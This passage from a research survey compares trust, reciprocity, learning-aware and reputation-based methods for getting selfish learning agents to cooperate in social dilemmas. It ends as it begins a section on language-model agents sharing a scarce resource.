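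In Pant and Yu's environments, trust changes the payoffs, so an agent that loses its partner's trust can earn less even if the partner keeps acting as before. With ETL, a greedy agent suffers only if its neighbours change their behaviour. Experiments in Pant and Yu's environments can show how learners behave when trust already affects payoffs, but not whether adding a trust score to a selfish learner would make it cooperate.

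An older method applies trust to messages. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) placed 9 or 16 agents on a grid and asked them to agree on the correct value, which could be 0 or 1 but was always 1. In each step, an agent picked at random from its own value and those its neighbours sent. Unreliable agents always sent 0, and their errors could spread through the whole grid.

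Each reliable agent keeps a yes-or-no trust score for every neighbour and ignores messages from those it distrusts. It uses Q-learning to decide which score to flip, if any. Its reward is 1 when it and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and -1 otherwise. The agent therefore needs to know which neighbour sent each message and to receive a reward that depends on whether the group got the answer right.

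Agents that learned whom to trust gave more correct answers than agents that trusted everyone. But the learning agents weren't good at identifying unreliable neighbours, and they often ignored reliable ones. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, an agent that trusts nobody. Such an agent would keep its starting value, which was correct between 70% and 100% of the time, depending on the experiment. More importantly, the reliable agents all wanted the same outcome and had no reason to cheat each other. The experiments show that agents can learn to filter out bad information, which is easier than getting selfish agents to share.

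### Knowing who is greedy in the Tower

Identifying a greedy agent helps only if the others can do something about it. Suppose the three sharing agents in the Tower know which agent is greedy and which floor it is on. If it is on one of the bottom two floors, the agents above it can eat all 4 units and leave it nothing. If it is on one of the top two floors, they can't stop it from eating 2.

All four agents then average 1 unit a round, whereas the other three would average 0.75 if they didn't respond to the greedy one. Knowing which agent is greedy lets the others recover what they lost and return to sharing as soon as it does. But the threat of a response is weak, because the greedy agent still averages as much food as it would by sharing. Even with perfect information, the others can't punish it more severely, because the platform always reaches the top floors first.

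### Direct reciprocity between two learners

Two agents that keep meeting can respond to each other's moves without a trust score. Geng and colleagues applied their stability test to two Q-learners that play the donation game repeatedly and remember only the last round. Constant defection always passes the test. When exploration is rare, two cooperative strategies can also pass:

- The unforgiving strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and never again after that, is stable if δ > c/b.
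- Win-stay lose-shift is stable if δ > c/(b − c).

Both conditions compare the gain from one defection with the later loss it causes. Against an unforgiving partner, a defector receives b once and nothing afterwards. A cooperator earns b − c every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. This exceeds b if δ > c/b.

An agent that defects against a win-stay lose-shift partner saves c now. Both agents then defect for one round, each losing the b − c it would have gained from cooperating, before they return to cooperation. Defecting leaves the agent worse off if δ(b − c) > c. Because the punishment lasts only one round, it deters defection only if agents value the future more than they would need to under a longer punishment. If b is no more than 2c, it can't deter defection however much they value the future.

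Exploration changes both conditions. For b = 4 and c = 1, the formulas that Geng and colleagues derive give these ranges:

| Exploration rate ε | Unforgiving strategy is stable if δ is | Win-stay lose-shift is stable if δ is |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | above 0.25 | above 0.33 |
| 0.01 | between 0.25 and 0.99 | above 0.34 |
| 0.1 | between 0.29 and 0.93 | above 0.43 |
| 0.3 | between 0.42 and 0.89 | above 0.79 |
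| 0.5 | above 0.67 | never |

Surprisingly, the unforgiving strategy has an upper limit because agents can be too patient for it. After a defection, the strategy requires both agents to defect forever. But an exploring partner occasionally cooperates at random, and if the agent happens to cooperate in the same round, both go back to cooperating. A patient agent would rather keep cooperating and lose c each time for this chance than defect forever, so it abandons the strategy. Win-stay lose-shift doesn't have this problem because it restores cooperation by itself.

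Simulations fit this analysis. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, learners that started by always defecting came to play win-stay lose-shift. The unforgiving strategy would have required δ below 0.985 at the lowest exploration rate they reached, 0.01.

Tit-for-tat isn't stable between two learners at any exploration rate. If an agent's partner plays tit-for-tat, an agent that cooperates now loses c and gains b in the next round, whatever happened in the last round. When δ is above c/b, cooperating is the best choice even after the partner has just defected, so the agent learns to always cooperate instead of retaliating as tit-for-tat does. Its partner then does better by defecting. When δ is below c/b, the best response to tit-for-tat is to always defect.

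This applies only when both agents are learning. A partner programmed to play tit-for-tat never changes its strategy, so it can teach a patient learner to cooperate for as long as they play. Tit-for-tat can also be a step towards cooperation between learners. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues had agents learn to choose among 100 strategies instead of single moves. The population first favoured constant defection, then tit-for-tat, then a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. After that, it cycled among several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

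Win-stay lose-shift is never stable with the payoffs that Chen and colleagues used. Two patient learners that explore little could still sustain cooperation with these payoffs, but only by using the unforgiving strategy.

### When a move goes wrong

An agent that sees its partner's moves can still misjudge them if some are unintended. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which chance sometimes flips a move before it takes effect. Reciprocal strategies then retaliate too much because they treat every defection as deliberate. The paper proposes that an agent use what it has learned about its partner to estimate which move the partner intended.

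For example, suppose that chance flips one move in ten. A partner that has intended to cooperate 95% of the time now appears to defect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it meant to cooperate is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 68%

If the agent had thought cooperation and defection equally likely, the probability that the same move was an accident would have been only 10%. An agent that knows its partners can forgive a reliable one without also forgiving a stranger. ETL can't make this distinction between members of a group because it has only a single trust state.

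In the experiments, inferring intentions helped an agent with partners that reciprocate but reduced its reward against opponents it could have exploited. When both agents inferred each other's intentions and accidents were frequent, their errors reinforced each other and cooperation failed.

### Agents that take the partner's learning into account

An ordinary learner treats its partner as part of the environment. It looks for the action that brings the most reward given what the partner does now, and ignores how its own behaviour will change what the partner learns. A learning-aware agent takes that effect into account, so it may give up some reward now to teach its partner to cooperate later.

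*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA, a 2018 method whose agents used an explicit model of how their opponent updates its policy. Separately trained agents had kept defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but LOLA agents unexpectedly learned to play tit-for-tat. A 2022 method, M-FOS, let agents influence an opponent's learning without such a model.

Tit-for-tat can emerge here even though it fails the stability test for ordinary learners, because the test assumes that an agent treats its partner's strategy as fixed. A learning-aware agent has a further reason to retaliate, since its partner would learn to exploit it if it stopped.

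In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave agents long records of past play, which contain traces of how the other agents were learning. They also proposed an explanation of when such agents cooperate, starting from one agent's ability to extort another.

Extortion here means rewarding a partner just enough that it keeps cooperating, while taking most of the benefit. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 1. An agent can extort its partner by never cooperating after the partner defects and cooperating five times out of seven after the partner cooperates. A partner that always defects soon earns nothing, while one that always cooperates earns 2 × 5/7 − 1 = 0.43 a round, so a partner that learns from its rewards will cooperate. The extorting agent earns 2 − 5/7 = 1.29 a round, three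 times as much as its partner.

The strategy fails when two agents use it on each other. Each answers cooperation with cooperation only some of the time and always answers defection with defection, so cooperation dies out and both earn nothing. But each agent's attempt to extort the other gives the other a reason to cooperate more, because each act of help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and brings back 2 × 5/7 = 1.43 on average.

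### Google's experiment with unnamed partners

Earlier methods needed either a model of how the partner learns or a division between agents that learn quickly and agents that learn slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents need neither. The researchers used sequence models, which are neural networks that choose each move based on the whole history of the game. Such a model can adapt to a partner during a game without changing its weights, which training adjusts between games.

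The agents played 100-round games with the payoffs of the extortion example. A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced.

The researchers tried two training methods, and both led to cooperation between the learning agents, averaged over 10 runs with different random seeds. One was a standard actor-critic method. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a model to predict moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and raises the probability of moves with better predicted results.

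Most of the fixed opponents gave the agents no reason to cooperate. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating benefits an agent only if it raises the chance that the opponent cooperates next by more than about 50 percentage points. If longer-term effects are ignored, only about one in eight randomly drawn strategies meets this condition. The trained agents defected heavily against opponents that failed to reciprocate, yet practising against them helped the agents learn to cooperate with each other.

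Weis and colleagues trace this result through four steps, and they tested the first three separately:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. **Vulnerability to extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner's behaviour lets the partner steer it.
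3. **Mutual extortion.** They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and training between games reinforced the change.
4. **Cooperation.** In the mixed population, all of this happens together. The fixed opponents keep the agents adaptive, so each learning agent can influence the others.

The evidence for the third step is weaker with the standard method. Agents trained that way moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back to mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Those agents had also extorted more effectively in the second step, earning about 1.25 a round compared with about 0.9 under the other method.

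Two ablations tested whether the agents needed to work out who they were facing. One gave each agent its opponent's identity at the start of the game, either as the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or as a signal that the opponent was another learner. The other removed the fixed opponents. Both ablations led to mutual defection.

Knowing the partner's identity destroyed cooperation. An agent that knows what kind of partner it faces doesn't have to learn from that partner's behaviour. It can use one policy for fixed strategies and another for learners, and its partner can no longer influence it by rewarding cooperation. Without varied partners, an agent has no need to become adaptive.

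The harm came from a label that made the partner's moves less useful during training, not from information about the partner in general. The agents in the successful version saw every move their partner made, which is more than ETL requires.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different kind of learner. Agents cooperated less when they were told who their opponent was, because a defector could profit by learning to exploit a single agent, while a cooperator had to learn to protect itself from many. Agents relied less on identity when they could see their opponents' last 5 or 10 moves. Identity was more useful for choosing partners, because it let cooperative agents seek each other out and avoid exploiters.

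A better model of the partner may not be enough on its own, either. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents that learned about their partner's tendencies cooperated only slightly more than agents that didn't. Giving weight to the partner's payoff increased cooperation much more, and cooperation was already close to its maximum at weights of 0.5 or more. Agents that give this weight are not purely selfish, whereas those in Google's experiment were.

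The Google result has limited scope because the experiment covers one game with two players, in which each agent can attribute every bad outcome to its only opponent. In a shared fishery, an agent would have to influence several others at once through a stock they all affect.

The fixed length of the games is another concern, because agents that know which round is last have no reason to cooperate, even in earlier rounds. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable model might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end.

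### Comparing the methods

ETL needs the least information, and its trust update takes only a few calculations per step. It needs more memory than the few extra numbers per agent that Chen and colleagues mention, because they define its long-term memory as a record of every step since the beginning. Learning-aware training is far more demanding. Predictive policy improvement used 20,000 games in each of 30 training phases, plus 200,000 games for preparation.

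These learners could also be a threat to agents with ETL. Adapting to its partner made the frozen agent in Google's experiment vulnerable to extortion, and an agent with ETL also adapts, because its trust depends on its recent rewards. A learner trained against ETL could probably discover how often it can defect without losing ETL's trust, but nobody has tested this.

In the table below, "tested" means researchers observed the result in an experiment or simulation. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the method works or from the calculations above.

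| | Information needed | Computation | Protection from exploitation | Use in anonymous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ETL** | Own rewards and local surroundings | Low, but stored experience grows (inferred) | Limits losses to constant defectors (tested); a partner that defects occasionally can keep its trust (inferred) | Works in groups of four (tested); weaker in large groups (inferred) |
| **Trust score for each partner** | Each partner's identity, and its actions or their effects | One score per partner, plus the cost of tracking them (inferred) | Reduces the harm from unreliable messages (tested); deceptive partners may regain trust cheaply (inferred) | Unsuitable, because agents must recognise each other (inferred) |
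| **Fixed reciprocal strategies** | The last move of a returning partner | Almost none (inferred) | Tit-for-tat loses only one round to a constant defector (tested) | Unsuitable if partners change every round (inferred) |
| **Learning-aware training** | The history of moves in the current game, and varied opponents in training | Hundreds of thousands of training games in Google's study (tested) | Agents defect against partners that don't reciprocate (tested); adaptive agents are open to extortion (tested) | Works with one unnamed partner at a time (tested); probably harder in groups (inferred) |

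## What does reputation add, and what does it cost?

Direct reciprocity works only if partners meet again. In a large population, two agents may never meet twice, so an agent that exploits its partner has no retaliation to fear. With reputation, others can observe how an agent behaves and pass the information on, so its later partners can reward it or refuse to help it. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explains that people who know others are judging them start to value a good reputation because it raises their chance of receiving help from third parties.

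The simplest kind of reputation is an image score, which rises by one point when someone helps and falls by one when they refuse. Others help only those with a positive score. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a test of this idea with eight groups of ten Swiss students. Each student could give up 2 francs so that another received 4. They knew each other only by pseudonym, could see the recipient's earlier choices, and knew that the recipient could not pay them back directly. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports that people in such experiments reward those who have been generous to others.

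### Refusing to help an agent with a bad reputation

An assessment rule turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* lists the four rules that researchers study most. They agree on how to judge actions towards agents in good standing and differ only on actions towards agents in bad standing:

| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
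|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |

Suppose agent A has exploited several partners and has a bad reputation, and agent B refuses to help it. Under image scoring, B's reputation depends only on its own action, so B now has a bad reputation too, even though cooperation depends on someone refusing to help exploiters. Under stern judging, B keeps its good reputation and would have lost it by helping. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule emerged in a model of natural selection within and between groups. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since punishment under the rule is unrelenting and forgiveness is prompt.

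The difference becomes large once reputations are occasionally wrong. Suppose everyone helps good agents and refuses bad ones, and one reputation in a thousand comes out wrong. Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a bad agent gets a bad reputation too. Bad reputations pass from agent to agent, and new errors keep adding to them, until half of the agents have bad reputations and agents help each other only half of the time. Under stern judging, refusing a bad agent does not harm the refuser's reputation, so 99.9% of agents have good reputations at any time.

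### How often must partners see an agent's reputation?

Geng and colleagues worked out when learning agents keep cooperating under image scoring. In their model, an agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. Helping good partners and refusing bad ones is stable if

δq > c/b

An agent that refuses to help a good partner keeps c, the amount it would have given up by helping. In the next round, its new partner sees its bad reputation with probability q and withholds help worth b. Refusing leaves the agent worse off only if the expected loss, δqb, is larger than c. With c = 1, b = 4 and δ = 0.95, partners must see each other's reputations at least 26% of the time. If b is only 2, this rises to 53%.

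This condition comes from a simulation in which agents always refused bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones. Image scoring gives the same reputation for helping either kind, so if the agents had learned both, helping a bad partner would have been worthwhile whenever helping a good one was. Agents would then help everyone, a bad reputation would no longer have consequences, and refusing would become the better choice. *Partner Choice* describes the same dilemma as image scoring's critical weakness, and *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* notes that image scoring can't resist errors or constant defectors.

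Stern judging avoids this because refusing to help a bad partner both saves the cost of helping and earns a good reputation. It is one of the "leading eight", assessment rules that can sustain cooperation when each is paired with a particular way of acting. Geng and colleagues found that when agents almost always see reputations, all eight are stable if δ > c/b, which is also the condition for an unforgiving strategy to be stable between two partners who keep meeting.

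### Q-learners with reputation labels

A stable arrangement is useful only if learners can reach it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten Q-learners public reputation labels, which a central authority assigned by stern judging. The agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode, for 10,000 episodes. When helping gave the partner five times what the helper gave up, the labels made almost no difference, and most agents learned to defect whatever label their partner had. At ten times, cooperation reached only about 40%. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful strategies, had predicted 70% or more at the fivefold benefit.

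Constant defection is stable even under a good assessment rule. If everyone ignores reputations, an agent gains nothing from having a good one. The agents also have to agree on what the labels mean, because "help those labelled 1" and "help those labelled 0" can each work if everyone does the same.

The learners' tables may have made the problem harder because they distinguished situations by the partner's reputation but not the agent's own. The Q-learning update therefore could not directly credit an act of help with the better treatment that followed. Geng and colleagues simulated agents that saw both reputations, and those agents moved from constant defection to each of the leading eight.

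Anastassacos and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to add fixed agents that always helped good partners and refused bad ones. When two of the ten agents were fixed in this way, the other eight reliably learned to do the same. The second was to give agents an extra reward based on how well their policy would do against itself, which raised cooperation to at most 75%.

The task became harder when the agents also had to learn how to assign reputations. Even when half of the population were fixed reciprocators, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. With both the fixed agents and the added reward, this rose to 80%. In about three quarters of cases, the agents settled on image scoring rather than stern judging.

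### A reward that depends on reputation

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) did without a central authority. Each agent in their method, LR2, learns one policy for acting and another for judging its neighbours. The neighbours' judgements form a reputation P between 0 and 1, which scales the agent's reward:

learning reward = game payoff × (β + (1 − β) × P)

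The weight β sets the share of its payoff that an agent learns from regardless of its reputation. At β = 0.5, an agent with the worst reputation learns from half of its payoff, and one with the best reputation learns from all of it. Suppose the payoff is 1.3 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual cooperation. An exploiter with the worst reputation then learns from a reward of 0.65, while a cooperator with the best reputation learns from a reward of 1. The game's payoffs are unchanged, but the rewards the agents learn from no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

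Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours, and ran each experiment five times. They compared LR2 with agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions and with agents that saw reputations but learned from their ordinary payoff. These were the cooperation levels in two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Payoff for exploiting / for being exploited | Past actions only | Reputation seen, reward unchanged | LR2 |
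|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 / −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 1.3 / −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The agents in the middle column are the most useful comparison with ETL because they kept a selfish reward. Reputation alone led them to cooperate when the temptation to defect was small, but it had no effect when the temptation was larger. LR2's success in the harder game therefore depends on the changed reward, which someone has to build into every agent.

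In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise how LR2 treats losses. The formula scales negative payoffs too, so an exploited agent learns from a larger loss if its reputation is high. At β = 0.5, a cooperator that loses 0.3 to a defector learns from the full loss if its reputation is perfect, but from a loss of only 0.15 if its reputation is the worst possible. This discourages agents with high reputations from cooperating early in training, when defectors are still common.

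The criticism is correct about the direction of the effect, although the formula never makes a loss larger than it was. It makes losses smaller when the reputation is bad, but not when the reputation is good. A designer could prevent this by scaling only the gains.

### Learning how to judge and how to act

COOPER, the method that Song and colleagues propose, leaves the game payoff unchanged and uses it to teach agents both how to judge others and how to act. Each agent keeps a private opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1. It combines its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network, which is the gossip part of the method, and acts on the result. It then revises its opinion of its partner using their last two interactions. During training, the payoff changes how the agent carries out all three steps.

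COOPER's agents learn mainly from the payoff, but training also pulls each agent's gossip-based opinions towards the average of its neighbours' opinions. This pushes agents to agree, which was difficult for learners given only labels, but it doesn't specify which behaviour is good.

Song and colleagues tested groups of ten agents and averaged the results over six runs. They used the donation game and a coin game on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is in the partner's colour. In the donation game, COOPER agents learned to cooperate from scratch on several kinds of network, while ordinary PPO learners ended up defecting. In the coin game, COOPER's gain was only moderate, and the researchers suggest that its agents need more information about past conduct.

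In tests that removed parts of the method, cooperation fell substantially without gossip and never emerged without direct experience. The second result was almost inevitable. All opinions start at zero and gossip only mixes existing opinions, so agents that learn nothing from their own dealings have nothing to pass on. The first result is more informative because it shows that second-hand information added something to what agents learned from their own partners.

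It is less clear that the agents learned a reputation rule like those in the theory. On fully connected networks, they tended to switch between cooperation and defection with each partner, which looks more like taking turns than stern judging. The agents also remembered their own history with each partner, so direct reciprocity may account for part of the cooperation.

A single COOPER agent did well among agents with fixed rules. When the others defected by default but cooperated with anyone whose reputation was high enough, it learned to build a good reputation. From a well-connected position in the network, it could also cause cooperation to spread among the others. But when some of the others cooperated unconditionally, it cooperated slightly less with them while maintaining its reputation with everyone else, so an agent that learns to manage its reputation can also learn whom it can safely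 exploit.

### Tracing an action through other agents' judgements

Reputation is difficult to learn from because its rewards arrive late and indirectly. An agent helps a partner, the partner reports it, the report changes the agent's reputation, and other agents then treat it better. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that calculates the effect of each of these steps and multiplies the effects together.

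For example, let an agent choose how much to give, from 0 to 1, at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4 per unit. Suppose that it gives 0.1 more than usual:

1. It pays 0.1.
2. The recipient's report rises by 0.1.
3. If reputation is the average of the last five reports, the agent's reputation rises by 0.02.
4. If partners give 0.8 more for each full point of reputation, the next partner gives 0.016 more, which is worth 0.064 to the agent.

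The report counts towards the average for about five rounds, so giving up 0.1 gains the agent about 0.32 in total. An ordinary learner would have to detect a gain of 0.064 per round among much larger random changes in its payoff. The Reciprocity Gradient calculates this gain, as well as indirect effects in which one agent's better reputation affects how others judge a third. To do so, the agent uses only public observations to model how each of the others acts and reports.

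In the main experiment, the learner faced a constant defector and an agent whose generosity rose with both its own reputation and its partner's. The learner chose both its gifts and its reports, and reached 99% of the payoff that Lin and colleagues use as their full-cooperation reference. Standard methods and LR2 settled on giving almost nothing to anyone.

This is a strong result for one learner in a fixed population. The other agents never changed their rules, so the learner's models of them stayed accurate. The result doesn't show that a whole population of such learners would establish or maintain a reputation system. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version, the learner also exploited partners in good standing when doing so raised its payoff, even though those partners used stern judging.

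The result was weaker when each pair met only once, which is when reputation matters most because direct reciprocity is impossible. The payoff dropped from 99% to 79% of the reference. The learner still adjusted its gifts to its partners' reputations, but its reports became the same for everyone. An agent that praises a generous partner gets much less in return if they will never meet again. This is a problem for any reputation system that relies on selfish agents for its reports, because informative reports mostly benefit others.

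### When reputation sets the exploration rate

The closest relative of ETL is a method in which reputation controls how much an agent explores. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, gave Q-learners a public score from 0 to 100 that rises when they cooperate and falls when they defect. Agents whose score is lower than their neighbours' average explore more, and agents with a higher score explore less:

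ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh(η × (own score − neighbours' average) / 100))

Here ε₀ is the exploration rate of an agent whose score equals its neighbours' average, and η sets how strongly reputation matters. The function tanh keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. With ε₀ = 0.02 and η = 1, the rule gives these rates:

| Own score compared with neighbours | Exploration rate |
|---|---|
| 100 points lower | 39% |
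| 50 points lower | 12% |
| equal | 2% |
| 50 points higher | 0.3% |
| 100 points higher | 0.1% |

Both methods use a score to decide when an agent should explore. Trust in ETL reflects how others' behaviour has affected the agent, while reputation reflects how the agent has behaved towards others. After a defection, ETL can make the victim explore more because its trust has been disturbed, whereas the reputation rule makes the defector explore more. In the Tower, a greedy agent always finds food, so its trust could stay steady and ETL would give it little reason to change, but a bad reputation would keep it exploring.

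Li and colleagues placed 40,000 agents on a 200 × 200 lattice, where each played a mild Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. They ran each setting 20 times, for 100,000 rounds per run. Cooperation rose when low-standing agents explored more and fell when the researchers reversed the rule. Making the reputation score more sensitive, so that low-scoring cooperators gained extra points and high-scoring defectors lost extra points, raised cooperation further. The two changes together raised it more than either did alone.

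In the main experiments, though, reputation was also part of the reward. A typical setting gave reputation 60% of the weight and the game payoff 40%. With these weights, the lattice in one version of the game settled into roughly a checkerboard of cooperators with good reputations and defectors with bad ones, with about 60% cooperation. When reputation had 90% of the weight, almost all agents cooperated. The researchers calculated that at that weight, cooperating brings a higher immediate reward than defecting however many neighbours cooperate, so the agents no longer face a dilemma.

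Li and colleagues removed reputation from the reward to separate the two effects. Cooperation was still higher when exploration depended on reputation than when the exploration rate was fixed, but it was much lower overall than when reputation counted towards the reward. This is the best available evidence that a social signal can promote cooperation through exploration alone, which is part of the claim made for ETL.

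It doesn't show that the agents had found cooperation worthwhile. If defectors are 50 points below their neighbours and cooperators 50 points above, defectors try a random move about 37 times as often as cooperators do. These random moves then turn many more defectors into cooperators than cooperators into defectors, and cooperators seldom find out what defecting would earn them. ETL raises the same doubt, because its agents explore less when things go well. Researchers haven't tested in either case whether cooperation is each agent's best response.

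*Emergence of cooperation*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses reputation differently. When an agent's neighbours have good reputations, its reward gives more weight to their average payoff and less to its own. The population cooperated fully while the temptation to defect was small, but switched abruptly to full defection as the temptation grew. Near the threshold, the same settings could lead to either outcome, depending on the random starting conditions. ETL might have a similar threshold, but Chen and colleagues did not vary the temptation in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

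### Reputation in the apple game

Most of this research uses games in which nothing can run out. Wu and Silva (*Gossip Agents*, 2026) instead tested reputation in Harvest, a game in which earlier learners stripped the map of apples and then drove each other away with beams. Each of the ten agents forms opinions of the agents it can see. Taking one of the last two apples in view counts as bad conduct, and so does firing the beam at an agent in good standing. Agents average their opinions with those of others within a certain distance, which Wu and Silva varied from zero to the whole map.

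Over ten runs, agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each per episode, while agents without them fell to about 50 as they learned to deplete the map. When agents shared opinions more widely, they harvested more sustainably and aimed more of their beams at agents with bad reputations. But when every agent shared opinions with all the others, the harvest became less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then became a target wherever it went and had little chance to recover. Sharing only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without making the harvest less equal.

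Here, too, reputation changed the reward. In each step, an agent received its current reputation, from −1 to 1, plus 1 for any apple it picked. Agents picked far less than one apple per step, so a good reputation could add more to their reward than apples did. The experiment shows that reputation can protect a shared resource when agents are rewarded for reputation itself, but not that it would do so if they were rewarded only for apples.

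### Names, reports and disagreements

A reputation is useful only if it stays attached to the agent that earned it. Suppose that newcomers start in good standing, and that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 4. A cooperator among cooperators earns 3 points a round. A defector that takes a new name after every round earns 4, because each partner sees a clean record. Defecting this way earns less than cooperating only if each new name takes away more than 1 point. The designer could instead start newcomers in bad standing, but then every honest newcomer misses out on 4 points of help in its first round. Chen and colleagues designed ETL for settings such as anonymous game lobbies, where names are easy to replace or absent.

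Reputation also requires agents to share reports, and they may have reasons to lie. Wu and Silva assume that agents report truthfully and leave strategic gossip to future work. In a group of ten, nine agents can have an opinion of the tenth. If honest agents report 1 and liars report −1, the average turns negative once five of the nine lie. In a neighbourhood of three, two liars are enough. Sharing opinions more widely therefore makes it harder for a few liars to ruin a reputation, but spreads the damage further if they succeed.

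Honest agents can also disagree. Most of the theory assumes that everyone holds the same opinion of each agent, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calls a strong idealisation. Disagreement is especially harmful under stern judging. Suppose B believes A is bad and refuses to help it, while C believes A is good. C marks B down for refusing a good agent, although B followed the rule. An observer who shares B's opinion marks B up, so the disagreement about A becomes a disagreement about B. If agents never compare opinions, each mistake adds to the disagreement, until two agents agree about a third agent only half the time, no more often than by chance.

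Image scoring is less vulnerable here, because observers only have to see what B did. But bad reputations still pass from one agent to the next. Gossip can bring opinions closer together, though too much pressure to agree can reduce cooperation. In the LR2 experiments, agents cooperated most when agreement with others counted a fifth as much as the rest of the reward for judging. At the strongest temptation tested, they cooperated least when the two counted equally.

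ETL avoids all of these drawbacks. It needs no names or reports, and an agent can't lie about another agent's trust. But it can't single out a greedy agent, whereas a group with reliable reputations can stop cooperating with that agent and keep cooperating with everyone else.

Reputation can also separate greed from bad luck, if observers judge agents' actions rather than outcomes. If an agent takes its usual 10 tons of fish during a drought, observers who know the customary catch have no reason to lower its reputation. Wu and Silva's assessment rules lose part of this advantage. Under their rules, an agent that sees no apples nearby lowers the reputation of every other agent in view, whoever caused the shortage. A natural shortage would therefore damage everyone's reputation, much as it could damage trust in ETL.

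### A fair test

No published experiment appears to compare ETL with reputation directly. Their separate results can't be compared either, because the games, learners and group sizes differ, and many reputation methods change the reward, which ETL does not change.

A fair test would give every agent the same underlying learner and reward it only for its own harvest. The apple game would suit this better than the Tower, where even perfect knowledge of who is greedy can't push that agent's average below what it would get by sharing. Five versions of the learner would separate the main effects:

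- the plain learner
- the learner with ETL
- the learner with reputations it can see
- the learner with reputations that control only its exploration
- the learner with reputations shuffled at random among the agents, to check that any benefit comes from the information

The researchers would then vary the conditions that should favour one method or the other. They could add an agent that is always greedy, create a shortage that no agent caused, make some reports false, and increase the group from four agents to fifty. They should record the greedy agent's harvest as well as the group's, because a method hasn't solved the problem if it preserves the apples by letting one agent exploit the others.

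The most informative variable to test would be how often agents change names. If each agent gets a new name and a clean record with probability w after every round, the condition for image scoring becomes δq(1 − w) > c/b. With a benefit of 4, a cost of 1, δ = 0.95 and partners who see half of all reputations, refusing to help becomes profitable once w exceeds about 47%. The threshold would be different in the apple game, but reputation should still become less effective as agents change names more often, while ETL should perform the same at every value of w. From the value at which the two perform equally well, a designer could work out how long names have to last for a reputation system to be worth adding.

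## What happens when language-model agents share a scarce resource?

Chen and colleagues name large language models among the sophisticated agents that will need to collaborate in competitive settings, but they tested ETL only on small learners that keep their estimates in tables. With a language-model agent, a program describes the situation each round in a text called the prompt, and the model replies with an action. The model's weights normally stay fixed during the game, so it can learn from experience only if the prompt includes that experience. Unlike a Q-learner, it also starts with habits from its training.

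### GovSim

The best-known test of language-model agents on a shared resource is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. The five-agent lake in the fishery example comes from GovSim, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) summarises the other rules. Each agent is told to maximise its own long-run harvest. In each round, the agents choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone caught and can negotiate before the next harvest. The game ends after 12 rounds or once the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and for a river shared by factories.

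Most groups in the original study exhausted the resource, and larger commercial models survived more often than others. Groups did better when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone took a given amount. Kant-Q, the method that kept five Q-learners at 10 tons each, uses the same idea.

### How newer models do

Results since then depend heavily on the rules. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. In one version all four were equals. In another, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models tested:

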